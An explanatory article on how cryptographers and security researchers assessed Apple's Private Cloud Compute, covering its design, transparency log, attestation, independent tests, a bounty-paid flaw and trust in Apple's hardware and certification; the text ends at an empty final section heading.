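# How cryptographers and security researchers received Apple's Private Cloud Compute

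## What Apple built and why experts praised it

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system on which Apple runs AI requests that are too demanding for a user's iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple (2024) announced it on 10 June 2024 together with Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for rewriting and summarizing text, searching photos and talking to the Siri assistant. Apple claims that nobody but the user can read the data a device sends to PCC, not even Apple's administrators, and that outside researchers can check this for themselves.

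Cryptographers and security researchers began to judge those claims the same day. The most widely read of them was Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, who has returned to the subject several times since. The early reviewers assessed a system that ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. On 8 June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers and NVIDIA's processors, though its engineers write in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the core requirements have not changed.

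### Why the server has to read the request

With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating devices can decrypt the content, so the servers between them never see it. Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage made it common from about 2011. Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) that these projects took enormous effort but were simple in one respect, because the servers only had to pass on or store messages. When data needs processing, designers have usually had to choose between sending it to a server in readable form and doing all the work on the device, where processing power, memory and battery are limited. Even expensive iPhones typically put off photo analysis until they are charging overnight.

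The most capable large language models do not fit on a phone, so requests have to go to a server, where the model must process their actual words. In theory, homomorphic encryption could keep those words hidden, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Green objects that the best current schemes can handle only tiny models, which even a weak phone could run. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, an assessment by a security firm with a machine-learning team, admits that its reviewer first misread Apple's text as the start of an announcement that Apple had solved this problem, which would have been bigger news than PCC. Apple had not, and its servers decrypt the requests they receive.

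In their design post, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's engineers listed several ways an ordinary data center exposes its users. A software update may add logging that accidentally records private text. An administrator trying to rescue a failing server may copy user data along with everything else, and criminals steal administrators' passwords to get the same access. Users cannot see any of this, and they cannot check whether a company keeps its promise not to store their requests.

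### Apple's five requirements

Apple aimed for private inference, which means running an AI model on a server so that the operator cannot see the model's inputs or outputs. Apple's engineers set five requirements for the system.

- Stateless computation: a server may use personal data only to answer the request, and must keep nothing afterwards, including in logs or for debugging.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical mechanisms must impose the limits, and the guarantees must not depend on outside components whose behavior is hard to analyze.
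- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff must have no special way in, even during a serious outage, and no way to create one by loading extra software onto a running server.
- Non-targetability: an attacker must not be able to reach a chosen user's data without a broad attack on the whole system, which Apple would be likely to notice.
- Verifiable transparency: researchers must be able to inspect the PCC software and confirm that the live servers run that same software.

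Apple adapted much of the security design from the iPhone. Each server, which Apple calls a PCC node, has an Apple chip with a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that keeps cryptographic keys isolated from the rest of the system. Secure Boot checks at start-up that the node loads only an approved operating system, and code signing ensures that only approved programs run on it. The operating system is a stripped-down one based on iOS and macOS. Apple left out the remote shell, which administrators normally use to run commands on a distant server, as well as the debugging tools and the general-purpose log. Only a fixed set of measurements can leave the node.

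Apple also planned for its own mistakes. At every restart, the Secure Enclave makes a new random key for the node's data storage and does not save it, so any data a bug left there becomes unreadable at the next restart. Patrick Walsh of the encryption company IronCore Labs liked this safeguard but pointed out in *Analysis of Apple's New AI Private Compute Cloud* that Apple had not disclosed how often the nodes restart.

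### The path of one request

When a request, such as summarizing a long email thread, is too demanding for the phone alone, PCC has to verify that it comes from a genuine Apple customer without identifying which one. The phone uses a single-use credential based on a blind signature, which lets Apple sign a token without seeing it. In the textbook version, Apple has a public number e, a secret number d and a modulus N. The phone picks a random token t and a random number r, and sends Apple t·r^e mod N. Apple checks that the device is entitled to the service, raises this value to the power d, and returns the result, which equals t^d·r. The phone divides by r and keeps t^d, a valid signature on t. When the phone later uses the token, Apple can confirm the signature but cannot connect it with the earlier exchange, because r hid the token when Apple signed it.

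The phone's internet address could still identify the user, so the request travels through another company's relay. PCC sees the relay's address instead of the phone's, and the relay cannot decrypt the request. *Unlocking Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent analysis, treats this separation of what users type from who they are as part of PCC's central claim, along with the promise to store nothing.

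Next, a load balancer, the machine that spreads work across the fleet, sends the phone a list of servers, or nodes, that are likely to be free. The list covers a small subset of the fleet, and the load balancer has no information about the user on which to base its choice. For each node on the list, the phone checks a certificate and an attestation, which is a statement signed by the node of exactly which software it is running. The attestation identifies the software by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The phone looks for this hash in a transparency log, a public record of software releases. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove them unnoticed. If the hash is not in the log, the phone sends that node nothing.

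All of these checks depend on a key built into the node's Secure Enclave. Engineers call such a component a root of trust because every later check assumes it is sound.

The phone encrypts the request, then encrypts its key separately for each node that has passed verification. The relay and the load balancer forward the request but cannot read it. One node decrypts the request, runs the model, encrypts the answer to send back and deletes the data. It also periodically recycles the memory that holds user data, in case any remains there.

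Much of the system's non-targetability comes from the short list of nodes that can decrypt each request. If the load balancer draws lists of m nodes evenly from a fleet of N, an attacker who has captured one node can decrypt at most about m/N of all requests, and cannot choose whose. In an ordinary cloud service, one captured server often holds the password to the entire customer database. Apple says outsiders can also audit the load balancer's choices statistically, to catch an attacker who has taken over both a node and the load balancer. Trail of Bits doubted this would stop such an attacker, who should be able to fake the statistics unless the auditing happens at the network level.

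Trail of Bits and Walsh both noticed a simpler gap. Apple strips identifying details from the information around a request, but it cannot strip them from the request itself. Walsh's example was a psychiatrist's notes on a named patient. An attacker who captured a node could read such notes in full and know who the patient was. But Apple's design takes away the attacker's ability to go looking for that patient, which is most of the value of breaking in for an intelligence agency that is after a particular person.

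### The first verdicts

Green reviewed the design in a social media thread on 10 June 2024, which he began by saying he had not yet made up his mind. He called building trustworthy computers the hardest problem in computer security and thought Apple was applying nearly everything the field had learned about it. According to Digital Trends' *Apple hasn’t answered the most important question about its AI features* (2024), he concluded that an excellent team given "a huge pile of money" and told to build the best private cloud in the world would probably have produced something like PCC.

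Green had reservations, among them that users might never learn when their data left the phone, but his overall judgment was favorable. Keeping all data on the phone is safer, he reasoned, but once people want features that a phone cannot run, the practical alternative to PCC is to send private data to OpenAI or to some less careful company. Green also thought that for many people, the party most likely to snoop is the company that sold them the device. PCC offered "a real commitment" that Apple would not look, which he called a big deal.

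In January 2025, Green described PCC as a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption. It gathers a great deal of valuable data in one place, and its safety depends on Apple getting many complicated pieces of hardware and software right, whereas encryption depends on mathematics. He still found it obviously better than servers that a company's employees can presumably log into. His opinion on whether the operator can see users' data barely changed in two years. After the expansion of June 2026, he wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *The future of Siri* that PCC was "probably good enough" to keep both Apple and Google out of users' data.

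Trail of Bits published its review four days after the announcement and recommended Green's thread to its readers. It rated the design excellent as conventional security and gave more specific reasons than anyone else, because its staff had spent years attacking machine-learning software. Most such software uses Python, which leaves much to be decided while a program runs. One of the firm's attacks, Sleepy Pickle, exploits this to swap a model's internal values as a server loads it. Many AI systems also compile code as it runs to make Python faster, and the compilers that do this have long had holes that let attackers run their own programs. Apple wrote its AI software for PCC in Swift, which developers compile in advance, and the nodes refuse any code that Apple has not signed. Trail of Bits expected this to prevent both kinds of attack. It also noted that Apple was giving up some ability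 to monitor its servers in exchange for privacy, and that nobody had applied non-targetability to machine learning before.

Trail of Bits noted that Apple could meet its first requirement, to keep no user data after answering a request, only if it did not use PCC to train models on that data. Traces of the data would otherwise remain in the models. Apple's post mentioned only inference, which Trail of Bits took as a sign that training was not planned, but the firm wanted Apple to say so.

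Other reviewers were most impressed that outsiders would be able to check Apple's work. In a short note, *Private Cloud Compute*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) singled out the enforceable guarantees and the verifiable transparency. An audit normally goes out of date with the next software update, but Apple had proposed a way for phones to refuse any update missing from the public log. The security analyst Rich Mogull (2024), in *On TidBITS*, called the arrangement "trust but verify on steroids" and could not recall seeing anything like it, certainly not at this scale. He was also impressed that Apple had assumed from the start that a sophisticated attacker would get physical access to its servers, since Apple's adversaries include governments.

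Walsh's praise should be treated with some caution, because IronCore Labs sells encryption for AI data and gains when customers come to expect it. He wrote that Apple had set a very high bar for everyone else, but also that the existing bar had been very low. In his account, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had done nothing to hide users' prompts from themselves, although Microsoft already rented out processors that could have helped. Some of the enthusiasm in June 2024 arose because a large company had tried at all.

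Privacy advocates were positive but cautious. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told USA Today in September 2024 that the idea looked good "conceptually" and that Apple's openness was welcome. In the interview, excerpted in MacDailyNews' *How does Apple Intelligence protect users’ privacy* (2024), he added that it would take time to learn whether the system worked, and advised people not to share anything too personal in the meantime. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology saw a lot of innovation but also open questions about how effective it would be. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, only called PCC an acknowledgment that confidentiality is a major concern, in the full article reprinted as BusinessGhana's *Apple is launching new AI features*. The Mozilla Foundation thought Apple's promises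 sounded good but required a lot of trust in a company that puts its profits first.

Their caution was reasonable, because people outside Apple had little to examine yet. Green and Trail of Bits were judging a blog post, and Trail of Bits said so in a disclaimer at the top of its review. The experts WIRED consulted later that year found PCC promising but had not spent significant time on it, according to MacStories' *Craig Federighi on Apple’s Private Cloud Compute Architecture*. Apple says in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* that it gave auditors and a few chosen researchers early access in the weeks after the announcement. Everyone else had to wait until 24 October 2024, when Apple released a detailed security guide and the Virtual Research Environment (VRE), a set of tools for running the PCC node software in a virtual machine on a Mac.

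## What outsiders can check, and whether it holds for the live servers

Since October 2024, anyone with a suitable Mac has been able to download and run the software that Apple says is on its PCC nodes. Whether this reveals anything about the machines in Apple's data centers depends on an argument that Apple made in its design post of June 2024. It has four premises:

- Apple enters the hash of every PCC software release in the transparency log.
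- Apple publishes the files of every release, and anyone can confirm that they match the log.
- Researchers can work out from the files what the software does with user data.
- A user's device sends data only to nodes that attest to running a release in the log.

If all four hold, the software researchers have inspected is the same software that answers requests. This conclusion also depends on the node's hardware and attestation keys being trustworthy, which is a separate dispute.

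### The log

Public logs of this kind commonly store their entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which the operator signs. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash. Proving that a release is in the log takes only about log₂ n hashes for a log of n entries, or about ten for a thousand releases.

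The log is mainly useful against secret special versions of the software. To run spying software on a few nodes, Apple would have to log it too, and researchers would notice the extra release.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), a proposal for grading how open such systems are, points out two limits of logging releases. A log entry makes a release discoverable but does not mean that anyone has examined it. The operator might also show different people different versions of the log, so that a chosen phone finds an entry that researchers never see. Outsiders can prevent this by comparing their copies or by acting as witnesses who countersign the final hash. The proposal would have an independent party run the log, but Apple publishes PCC's log itself and gives researchers tools to check its consistency. When Apple released those tools,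 a commenter on Hacker News called the release great but hoped Apple would add witness signatures.

Apple can also delay publishing a release's files. It promised to publish them within 90 days of logging the release, or when related software updates become available, if that is sooner. The second condition is presumably meant to stop attackers from studying a security fix before Apple has sent it to its other devices. But phones check only that the release's hash is in the log, so a release can handle requests before any outsider has seen its files. If Apple logged a harmful release on 1 March, it could have until 30 May to publish the files. Apple could not quietly remove the log entry afterwards, so the log is more useful for exposing misconduct later than for preventing it.

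### Reading software without its source

Apple promised to publish all of the binaries, the files of machine instructions that a computer runs, but only some of the source code from which they are compiled. Green called this "a sticky point" on the day of the announcement, in posts that Michael Tsai (2024) collected in *Private Cloud Compute* on his software blog. Researchers would have to reverse-engineer the binaries, working backwards from the machine instructions to what a program does, which Green found "a little suboptimal." The developer Jeff Johnson called Apple's talk of transparency "a bad joke" for software that is mostly closed. Trail of Bits expected reverse engineering to be difficult, and perhaps impossible for Apple's custom machine-learning hardware.

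In October 2024, Apple released source code for several important parts of the system, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that decides whether to trust a node, and the filter that limits what a node can write to its logs. These are sensible choices, because an error in any of them could expose user data directly. But Apple did not make the code open source. In Tsai's roundup of reactions that month, the developer Saagar Jha noted that the license was limited to 90 days. Apple had also promised to include unencrypted versions of the Secure Enclave's firmware and the program that starts the operating system, which it had never done for any product.

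Researchers cannot confirm that the published source is what Apple compiled, because PCC lacks reproducible builds. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical binary and can compare its hash with the one in the log. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* also notes that reverse engineering is slower because Apple's binaries lack symbols, the names programmers give to parts of a program.

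Other companies vary in how much they let outsiders check. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework*, Intel publishes source, documentation and reproducible builds for the software modules behind its protected virtual machines. AMD publishes the source of its equivalent firmware, but without even basic documentation. Amazon released an outside audit of its Nitro system, but with no technical guarantee that the audited designs are the ones in use. Apple does worse than Intel on disclosure but better than Amazon on matching what reviewers see to what runs.

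The lack of reproducible builds matters less to researchers who read the binaries themselves. The log contains hashes of binaries, so these researchers are examining what the nodes load and do not need the source to match. But reading the binaries of a large system that changes with every update takes many hours of skilled work, and few outsiders have a reason to do it.

### A program that passes every check

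In September 2026 Apple announced Apple Reference Image, a way to certify that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw sensor data to PCC, which checks the camera's signature and develops the data into a JPEG. The program doing this has to see every pixel. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) asked whether attestation and the log can rule out that such a program secretly learns from the pictures.

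They wrote the phone's rule for accepting a program B as

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L,

where m(B) is the program's hash and L is the log. The phone accepts B if the attestation is valid and the hash is in the log. Nothing in the rule refers to what B does.

To demonstrate the gap, Husain and Nguyen built a small simulation with two servers, a client and a log. Each server ran a program that resized a photograph and returned it as a JPEG. One of the programs also trained a tiny neural network for a single step on a 64-by-64-pixel copy of the photograph and saved part of the gradient, the list of changes that would improve the network.

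That part of the gradient is as good as a copy of the picture. A neuron in the network's first layer multiplies the input x by its weights W and adds a number b, called the bias. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights equals the gradient for the bias times x:

∇W = (∇b) · x, and so x = ∇W / ∇b.

Anyone who has both gradients can recover x by division, as long as ∇b is not zero.

Husain and Nguyen put both programs in the log and sent each 27 photographs. Both programs passed the attestation and log checks every time and returned byte-for-byte identical files. The dishonest program kept about 48 kilobytes per photograph, from which Husain and Nguyen rebuilt the small copy with no error beyond rounding. It was at most about two milliseconds slower at the median. When they removed its hash from the log, the client rejected it, so the checks were working as intended.

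Husain and Nguyen stress that they did not reproduce PCC and have no evidence that Apple trains on these photographs. The exact recovery also needs favorable conditions, including a gradient from a single picture and a particular kind of first layer. The simulated server could write freely to its disk, whereas on a real PCC node a malicious program would also need a way around Apple's limits on storage and outgoing data. The result follows almost by definition, since the experimenters approved both programs themselves, but it usefully corrects the idea that a valid attestation proves good behavior.

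Researchers could catch such a program by examining the published binaries, but not by comparing the returned photographs. Its hash would differ from the unaltered version's, so a researcher watching the log would know there was a new release to examine. Comparing the old and new files should then reveal the code that computes the gradient and writes it to storage, though running the program and watching what it saves might be quicker. If Apple took the full 90 days to publish the binaries, the program could have been running for three months before researchers could examine it.

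Husain and Nguyen warn that the search could be harder than this, because a program's behavior also depends on its settings and on the weights of its neural networks. The weights are millions or billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can read them like code. They recommend that Apple bar the photograph program from keeping gradients or similar data, and block permanent storage and outgoing connections unless independent auditors have approved them.

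### Running the software on a Mac

Apple's VRE lets researchers run PCC software as well as read it. It needs a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. A researcher can pick a release from the log, start it in a virtual machine, send it requests, and pause or alter its programs to see how they work. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* accepts this form of review where a company will not share its source code, but considers access to the source ideal.

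The VRE differs from a real node in several ways.

| Part of the node | In the VRE |
|---|---|
| Programs that run on top of the operating system's core | Same as on a PCC node |
| Kernel (the operating system's core) and start-up process | Adapted to run in a virtual machine |
| Secure Enclave | Virtual version |
| Graphics processor | The Mac's own, through a virtual interface |
| AI models | Demonstration models |

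A test in the VRE can therefore show what the published programs do with a prompt, such as whether they leave a copy behind or log any of it. It cannot rule out a fault in the physical chips or in the parts of the kernel that Apple changed. Husain and Nguyen also note in a table that the "VRE is not the production fleet," so a test there cannot show how Apple has configured its live nodes, or how the load balancer and other services outside the nodes behave.

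This doubt predates the VRE. In June 2024, Green wrote that he did not understand "how you can tell whether the binary image in the log" is what a node is running. That July, after reading Mogull's favorable review, Tsai wrote that it was still not clear to him "how it can be proven" that the inspected image and the running one are the same.

Apple answers that attestation links the software researchers inspect to the live servers. Researchers can use the VRE to learn what a given release does, and the phone verifies that a live node is running that release. This answers Green and Tsai if the attestation is genuine. Users can also check the nodes' software status in logs on their own devices.

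The Hacker News commenters argued over how much this is worth. One said customers cannot verify Apple's claims because Apple controls both the servers and the software. Another, who was working on a transparency log, agreed that Apple has full control but thought the design was still useful because it reduces what users must take on trust and "forces the operator, in this case Apple, to explicitly lie." That seems the fairest description of what the scheme achieves, since an ordinary cloud company can mislead its users just by staying vague.

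When Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers in June 2026, it said it would publish all the binaries as before and would also give researchers access to live nodes in "research mode" through its bug bounty program, which pays people who report security flaws. It said details of the research program would follow later in the year. Access to live nodes would let researchers test real hardware and the unmodified kernel. Attestation would still be necessary, because researchers would have to infer that the nodes handling users' requests behave like the ones they were given.

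### A flaw in the start-up software

Apple added PCC to its bounty program in October 2024. It offered its largest reward, up to $1 million, for a remote attack that let an outsider run any code with any privileges. Researchers could earn up to $250,000 for accessing request data outside the protected part of the system, and up to $150,000 for doing so from a privileged position on the network. Apple offered up to $100,000 for getting a node to run code missing from its attestation, and $50,000 for finding an accidental data disclosure.

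By mid-2026 a researcher at the security company Sentry had earned $150,000 for finding a flaw, using the VRE, in darwin-init, the program that prepares a node for work when it starts. The program did not properly check where it was putting files as it unpacked them. Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3, and it is now listed as CVE-2026-20685 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

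Apple describes the danger more narrowly than Sentry does. In the catalog entry, which MITRE (2026) published on 18 May, Apple wrote only that an attacker "in a privileged network position" might be able to leak sensitive information. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the flaw medium, 6.5 out of 10, and recorded no exploitation. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) claims that an attacker could write files with full administrative rights during start-up, and that this compromised PCC's privacy and security guarantees. The researcher used the flaw to send a node's telemetry, the data about its operation, to an outside server.

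Sentry's attack relied on supplying the node's start-up configuration, which an ordinary internet user could not do. Apple's filters are also supposed to keep prompts out of telemetry. The reward fits Apple's description, since it equals the maximum for attacks from a privileged network position. Still, a way to write files as administrator on a machine that decrypts private requests is serious, and CISA's medium rating may understate it. That rating is based on the assumption that the flaw did not let an attacker alter anything, which is hard to reconcile with Sentry's account.

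The case supports Apple's claim that outsiders can use the VRE to find real problems. It also shows how little attestation proves about the quality of the software. MITRE's entry lists every release before the fix as affected, so phones had been accepting nodes with the flaw. Jha had warned of something similar in June 2024, arguing that someone who broke into a node, as spyware companies break into iPhones, could see what was inside while the node kept sending measurements "that attest cleanly."

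### Tests of the live service

Yannik Dittmar and colleagues, at two German universities and a Spanish institute, tested Apple's live servers. For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, they reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones that sends PCC requests and found that it uses the protocol Apple describes. They then altered the tokens that authorize requests and watched how the servers responded.

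Apple issues each user and device a long-lived token, which the device exchanges for batches of one-time tokens. Both kinds use blind signatures, and every request carries one of each. A gateway outside the node checks the one-time token, and the node checks the long-lived one.

| What Dittmar and colleagues sent | How the servers responded |
|---|---|
| A one-time token that had already been used | Accepted it two to five times, then refused |
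| An expired one-time token | Refused |
| Tokens from another Mac, or a mix from two Macs | Accepted |
| A long-lived token overwritten with zeros | Refused |
| A long-lived token with only its signature overwritten | Accepted |

Dittmar and colleagues restarted the Mac during the reuse test to rule out an open connection as the cause of the result. Apple's documentation said that PCC verifies that the one-time token came from the long-lived one, but the servers accepted mismatched pairs. The published source code also checks the long-lived token's signature, but that check apparently was not active on the live nodes.

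None of this let the researchers read anyone's prompts. The tokens mainly protect Apple from people who use the service without permission or too often. A normal device does not use a one-time token twice, and Dittmar and colleagues had to restore one from a backup to do so. An attacker who forged the signature would still need a valid one-time token to send a request. The missing check could matter more if Apple starts using long-lived tokens to block abusers.

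Another finding affects privacy more directly. Each one-time token comes with a random value, called a salt, that can link it to the long-lived token it came from. According to the published source code, the node that handles a request receives everything needed to make this link. An attacker who controlled a node could therefore tell which of its requests came from the same device, though not whose device it was. If one of those requests contained the user's name, the attacker would know who had sent the others. The attacker would see only the small share of requests that reached that node.

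The inactive signature check poses the biggest problem for the verification argument, because anyone relying on the published source would have been wrong about the live service. Apple may have switched the check off in a setting, and someone who examined the binaries might be able to tell. Outsiders could test this minor check by sending a bad token, but they have no comparable way to test whether a live node deletes their data.

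Dittmar and colleagues reported their findings to Apple before publication. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. That decision is defensible for rules that protect Apple's own capacity, but less so for the salt. In their June 2026 slides, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, the researchers concluded that PCC "adheres to its published protocol" but that some design choices could still expose private information unintentionally.

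They also looked for signs that PCC retains information about its users, and found that its answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is weak evidence that Apple deletes the data. A server that stored every prompt but never reused it would give the same answers, just as Husain and Nguyen's dishonest program returned the same photographs.

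## Whether the hardware and Apple itself can be trusted

Before a phone sends a request, it checks a signature that the PCC node makes with a key in its own hardware. People often confuse two reasons to doubt that signature. An attacker might break the hardware and read requests on a node that still passes every check. Or Apple, which designs the chips, signs the software and certifies the keys, might vouch for a machine that it should not. Better engineering reduces the first risk much more than the second, because Apple does the engineering itself.

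### Flaws in the chips

In his June 2024 thread, Green wrote that a system like PCC could have many "invisible sharp edges," including hardware flaws, problems in the attestation scheme and clever software exploits. He worried that researchers would struggle to detect many of them. Apple's published binaries and the VRE are little help in detecting flaws in the silicon.

Trail of Bits was most concerned about the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in a large language model. Apple's GPUs have had much less use in AI than NVIDIA's, which have had years of heavy use, so Apple's might still contain security flaws that other makers have fixed. The firm also expected Apple to write its GPU programs in Metal, a framework that, unlike Swift, does not prevent memory errors.

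Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) had recently shown that, on some GPUs, an attacker running a program on the same machine could read a language model's answers to someone else. A GPU has small areas of fast local memory where programs keep intermediate results, and language models use this memory heavily. The affected chips did not clear it between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported that the tests had found the problem on chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm but not on NVIDIA's.

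Trail of Bits and CERT/CC began contacting manufacturers in September 2023. Apple replied on 13 January 2024, three days before publication. It said its A17 and M3 chips included fixes, according to SC Media. Trail of Bits retested older devices that month and found an iPad Air with an A12 chip safe but a MacBook Air with an M2 still vulnerable. The M2 was still vulnerable in June 2024, when Apple announced PCC, and there seems to be no later public report on it. Apple's announcement described the nodes' chips only as custom Apple silicon, so reviewers could not tell whether the flaw affected PCC.

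LeftoverLocals would have been hard to exploit on PCC. The attacker needs a program on the victim's machine, and PCC nodes run only code that Apple has signed. Trail of Bits added that non-targetability makes it difficult for an attacker to reach the same node as a chosen victim. The flaw is still evidence that Apple's GPUs can leak data where NVIDIA's do not, and that Apple can be slow to respond when outsiders report a problem.

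### Guarding the machines and spreading the requests

Apple planned for an attacker with physical access to a node and enough skill to extract data while the node was processing it.

Apple's first defense is to make tampering difficult. At the factory, it lists each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, which should reveal a part that someone later adds or swaps. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again against independent records while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple waits until these checks are done to issue the certificate that phones require.

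These checks could still miss one expertly altered server. Apple's second defense, target diffusion, limits how many requests such a server could expose. As a made-up example, suppose the fleet has 10,000 servers and each phone encrypts its request for 50 of them. The altered server could then decrypt at most 0.5% of all requests. It would normally receive far fewer, because only one of the 50 servers has to process each request. To reach 0.5%, the attacker would also have to copy the encrypted traffic going to other servers.

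| What the attacker controls | Requests the captured nodes receive | Requests they could decrypt with copied traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 100 nodes | 1% | about 40% |
| 1 node and the load balancer | as many as the node can handle | up to 100% |

If an attacker has captured 100 nodes, or 1% of the fleet, the chance that a list of 50 nodes includes at least one of them is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). An attacker who can copy traffic therefore gains a lot from capturing a fairly small part of the fleet, so Apple's factory and data center checks matter more than they first appear to.

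The risk to one person also grows with each request they send. Someone who sends 20 requests a day makes 600 in a month. With these numbers, the chance that a single captured node receives at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰, or about 6%. If the attacker also copies traffic, the chance that the node can decrypt at least one rises to 95%. The attacker still cannot choose the person, and may not learn who it is. Target diffusion therefore protects well against a spy with a particular target, but less well against a blackmailer with no particular target.

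Apple's defense against an attacker who also compromises the load balancer is a statistical audit. An uncompromised load balancer would put each node on about 0.5% of lists, so a node that appeared on all of them would stand out. Trail of Bits objected that such an attacker could fake the statistics. This objection is strong if the audit uses figures from Apple's own systems, and Apple's announcement did not say where the figures would come from. But the objection is weaker if auditors collect the lists that phones actually receive, because the attack works only if phones get the biased lists. Requests do not identify the user to the load balancer, so it could not easily send unbiased lists only to the auditors.

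Trail of Bits also considered whether the load balancer might identify users through a side channel, an indirect clue such as timing. It thought only a government could afford to exploit both at once.

### Apple certifies its own machines

All of these defenses assume that Apple is trying to keep attackers out. Trail of Bits warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys." The firm did not describe an attack, but one could work like this:

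1. Someone creates a key on an ordinary server with no Secure Enclave protecting it.
2. Apple certifies the key as belonging to a genuine PCC node.
3. The server signs an attestation with the hash of a harmless release that is already in the transparency log.
4. The phone finds a valid certificate, a valid signature and a logged hash, and sends the request.

Researchers could read every published binary without detecting the attack, because the server would be running different software. The log would not reveal it either, because it would contain no new entry. The attack would require deliberate fraud inside Apple, a secret government order, or the theft of Apple's ability to issue certificates.

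The best outside evidence on this risk comes from Ernst & Young, an accounting firm that Apple hired to examine how it certifies nodes. The firm's report, *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls*, covers the year to 31 July 2025. It is a SOC 3 report, a standard type of audit of a company's internal controls. Apple now publishes one every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months.

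Apple issues the certificates in a ceremony that needs people from three separate Apple teams. A software toolkit runs five checks on each node, and one ceremony may cover thousands of nodes. The signing keys are in offline devices, and Apple says its controls also confirm that these devices have issued no certificates outside a ceremony. That control should catch step 2 of the attack. Ernst & Young concluded that Apple's controls had been effective, and reached the same conclusion for the year to 30 April 2026.

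In its audits, Ernst & Young gave no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity program or on the "performance or integrity" of its AI services. It did not examine users' devices or check physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which rent data center space to other companies. According to the audit reports, PCC uses such shared facilities as well as Apple's own data centers. This appears to contradict Apple's statement that the move to Google was PCC's first extension to third-party data centers, unless Apple meant that it had owned all the servers until then.

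Members of the public cannot rely much on the reports, because Ernst & Young wrote them for Apple, its enterprise customers and members of its program for security researchers, and other readers must agree not to rely on them. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) argues that attestation is valuable because it lets outsiders verify a service instead of trusting an annual audit. However, users still have to trust the audit for the certificates on which PCC's attestation depends.

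Still, three teams and an outside auditor make fraud harder to arrange and conceal. A user who expects Apple to cheat outright also has a bigger problem, because Apple writes the phone's software and could take the data there. PCC is more convincing as protection against a curious employee, a hacker with a stolen password, or a future manager who wants to see user data.

### Whether Apple could train on requests

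Trail of Bits worried that Apple might one day use PCC for training, calling this "an easy slope to slip into." Apple's first requirement for PCC, which its managers repeated in the SOC 3 reports, is that it use data only to answer the request. Read literally, this rules out training on requests, but Apple could change its policy and its software together.

Outsiders could not determine whether Apple had trained the model on users' requests just by querying it. Trail of Bits pointed to research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular data from a trained model. Nobody can formally prove that the data is gone by querying the model alone, so an auditor has to examine the training process. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* found that the service used the same model from December 2025 to early March 2026. That suggests PCC was not continually updating the model from users'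 requests, but any saved requests could still have been used to train a later one.

New services may complicate the promise. According to Husain and Nguyen, Apple's privacy notice for Apple Reference Image says that PCC sends sensor identifiers and some information about each photograph to Apple, which may use them to judge later photographs. The notice also says that Apple cannot access the raw photograph. This is very different from training on people's pictures, but Husain and Nguyen are right that a promise to delete photographs should also cover anything computed from them.

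### Why Apple did not simply use encryption

Green's January 2025 judgment that PCC is far weaker than encryption follows from all these possible failures. A bad chip or a wrongly issued certificate could expose readable text, whereas end-to-end encryption protects text even from an attacker who controls the servers. Green's other comparison, with ordinary AI services, clearly favors PCC. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude store chat histories and use them to improve their models.

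Homomorphic encryption would in theory give users the stronger guarantee and a capable server-side model. The arithmetic behind PCC's anonymous tokens contains a simple example. If a server has the encrypted numbers aᵉ and bᵉ, it can multiply them to get

aᵉ · bᵉ = (ab)ᵉ mod N,

which is the encrypted product, without learning a or b. A language model also needs addition, along with functions that are neither addition nor multiplication and that the server would have to approximate. Schemes that support both operations hide the data in random noise, and the noise grows with every multiplication. Before it drowns out the data, the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers with a slow extra calculation. A large model does billions of multiplications for each word it writes, through dozens of layers, so the cost becomes enormous.

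In Cryptography Engineering, Green expected this barrier to last a long time, and it appears to have held in 2026. Apple's new nodes in Google's data centers still decrypt requests, even though Apple had strong reasons to avoid exposing users' data to machines there. In November 2026, Husain and Nguyen reviewed other ways to process photographs privately. They expected one method, splitting the work between several computers so that none receives the whole picture, to be slow for large raw photographs. If that is impractical for developing one photograph, running a large language model on encrypted data is probably still much further from being practical.

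### Google, Intel and NVIDIA

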